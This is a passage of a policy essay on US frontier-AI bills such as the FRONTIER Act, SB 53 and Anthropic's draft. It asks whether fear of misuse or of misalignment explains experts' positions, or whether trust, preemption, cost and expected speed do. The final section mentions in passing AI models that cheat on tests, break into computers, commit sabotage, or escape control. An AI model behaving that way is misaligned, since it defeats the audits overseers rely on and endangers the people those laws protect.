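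Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer to dividing experts in the relevant way. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters disagreed about how important AI safety is. But Field studied what the experts believed and how well they knew the arguments, so the results don't show whether the two clusters would choose different legal duties. Neither survey can therefore confirm or refute the hypothesis.

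Even a survey that asked about both could mislead. Suppose that 80% of people who distrust AI companies want compulsory audits, as do 20% of people who trust them, and that the danger someone fears makes no difference. Suppose also that 75% of those who fear misalignment distrust the companies, but only 25% of those who fear misuse do. Support for audits would then be 65% among those who fear misalignment and 35% among those who fear misuse. This gap of 30 percentage points would look like strong support for the hypothesis, even though differences in trust caused all of it.

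An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could describe the same audit to everyone, but tell a random half that it checks whether the model helps with biological weapons and the other half that it checks whether the model commits sabotage. With 300 people in each half, the experiment would usually detect a true difference of ten points in support. The results would support the hypothesis if people who fear misuse were much keener on the biological weapons version and people who fear misalignment were much keener on the sabotage version.

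### Trust, preemption, cost and speed

Several other explanations fit the recent disputes better, and the evidence is clearest for preemption of state law. In July, Bullock called the discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI. But he judged that it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced too many state laws. The draft's duties and his view of the danger were the same in both judgements, so only preemption made his verdict unfavourable.

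Preemption also affects which compromises people will accept. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed SB 53, told Transformer that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play" when state laws are stronger. Cimino described opposing pressure from members of Congress who are reluctant to pass any law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. A proposal can therefore lose support because of what its sponsors concede to pass it, even if everyone likes its duties. Preemption by Congress can't explain the fight over SB 1047, though, because that was a state bill.

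Distrust of companies explains more of the cases. In a September 16 letter to the Senate's leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 20 organisations asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and no federal ceiling on state law. They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of FRONTIER, similarly said after the summer's break-ins, "We can’t run AI safety on the honor system", CFO Dive reported.

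The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual. The letter mentions loss of control, cybersecurity crimes and products that endanger users, but not a compute threshold. People with quite different worries agreed on duties. This looks like one of Sunstein's agreements, but the hypothesis predicts a split over duties.

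People who distrust companies may still support a law that leaves decisions to them. Encode and the Secure AI Project both signed the letter, but a year earlier both had sponsored SB 53, which lets each company decide what goes in its safety framework. They presumably sponsored it because it was the best law they could get.

Distrust of government probably explains the court procedure in Anthropic's draft. The government had taken the company's main product offline in June without a hearing. Hashim accepts that Anthropic wrote the bill partly to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch", but criticises it for letting that concern prevail. Mowshowitz, another critic, also takes the danger of abuse seriously, but thinks a formal power that companies can quickly challenge would be better than another improvised order like the one in June. So Anthropic and its critics disagree about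 whether it is worse for a government to block a safe model or to be unable to block a dangerous one.

President Trump said in September that existing powers were already adequate, according to Rozen. This suggests that he would not sign a new law, whichever danger it addressed.

Cost explains much of what happened to SB 53, whose opponents won a higher revenue test and lower fines. Cost is also the main objection in David Sacks's campaign against a threshold of 10^25. But cost to small firms can't directly explain why trade groups fought SB 315, since its audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The groups may have feared that the rules would later spread to smaller firms, or they may dislike regulation no matter who pays for it.

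Expected speed is harder to separate from fear of misalignment, because people who expect AI to improve itself soon usually also worry about losing control of it. Anthropic's history helps a little in separating them. In 2025 the company praised SB 53 for avoiding technical mandates, but by December 2026 Amodei wanted compulsory tests, evaluators inside the company and waiting periods. The company had feared both dangers throughout, but by then its models had found thousands of serious software flaws, and its co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year. Hashim cites Clark's forecast in arguing against the company's draft, which would have frozen the rules until Congress acted again. Congress has time to correct a weak law if dangerous systems are ten years away, but if they are one year away, a law that officials can't update may be out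 of date before it takes effect.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's new proposals have met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. When a company recommends rules for its own industry, many people ask what it stands to gain before they consider the danger the rules address.

Of these explanations, trust and preemption best fit the disputes of 2026. Both concern who should decide whether a model is safe enough, and people with the same fears can disagree about that. Cost mattered more in California in 2024 and 2025, when the argument was still mostly about whether to have binding rules at all.

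### Where the feared danger does matter

The written record also shows much agreement across the two dangers, misuse and loss of control. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's Code of Practice all cover both. CSIS finds an emerging consensus around publishing and following safety frameworks, both in state laws already passed and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Researchers who separate the dangers carefully, such as Shevlane and colleagues and Shah and colleagues, recommend measures against both. They don't have to choose, because a developer can test a model for help with weapons and audit it for sabotage in the same month.

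The hypothesis fits the extreme positions better. President Trump's June order dealt only with hacking ability, and the review it created does not include an alignment audit. MIRI's researchers, who mainly fear a superintelligent system that nobody can control, want to stop large training runs, which fear of misuse alone would rarely justify. Yet Anthropic also fears loss of control and wants training to continue under supervision. Fear of misalignment seems to make people willing to consider a halt, but whether they call for one also depends on how soon they expect containment to fail and whether they think other countries would stop too.

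Which danger people fear may also matter more once a law is in force than while politicians are negotiating it. Under Anthropic's draft, for example, the government can block a model only if the risk is imminent. For misuse, officials could have testers extract instructions for a weapon and show the judge the transcript. For misalignment, they would have to convince the judge that a model which had so far only cheated on tests and broken into a few computers was about to kill more than 50 people. Current audits can't supply that proof. Someone worried about biological weapons could therefore reasonably accept the rule after a few amendments, but it would almost never work for someone worried about misalignment.
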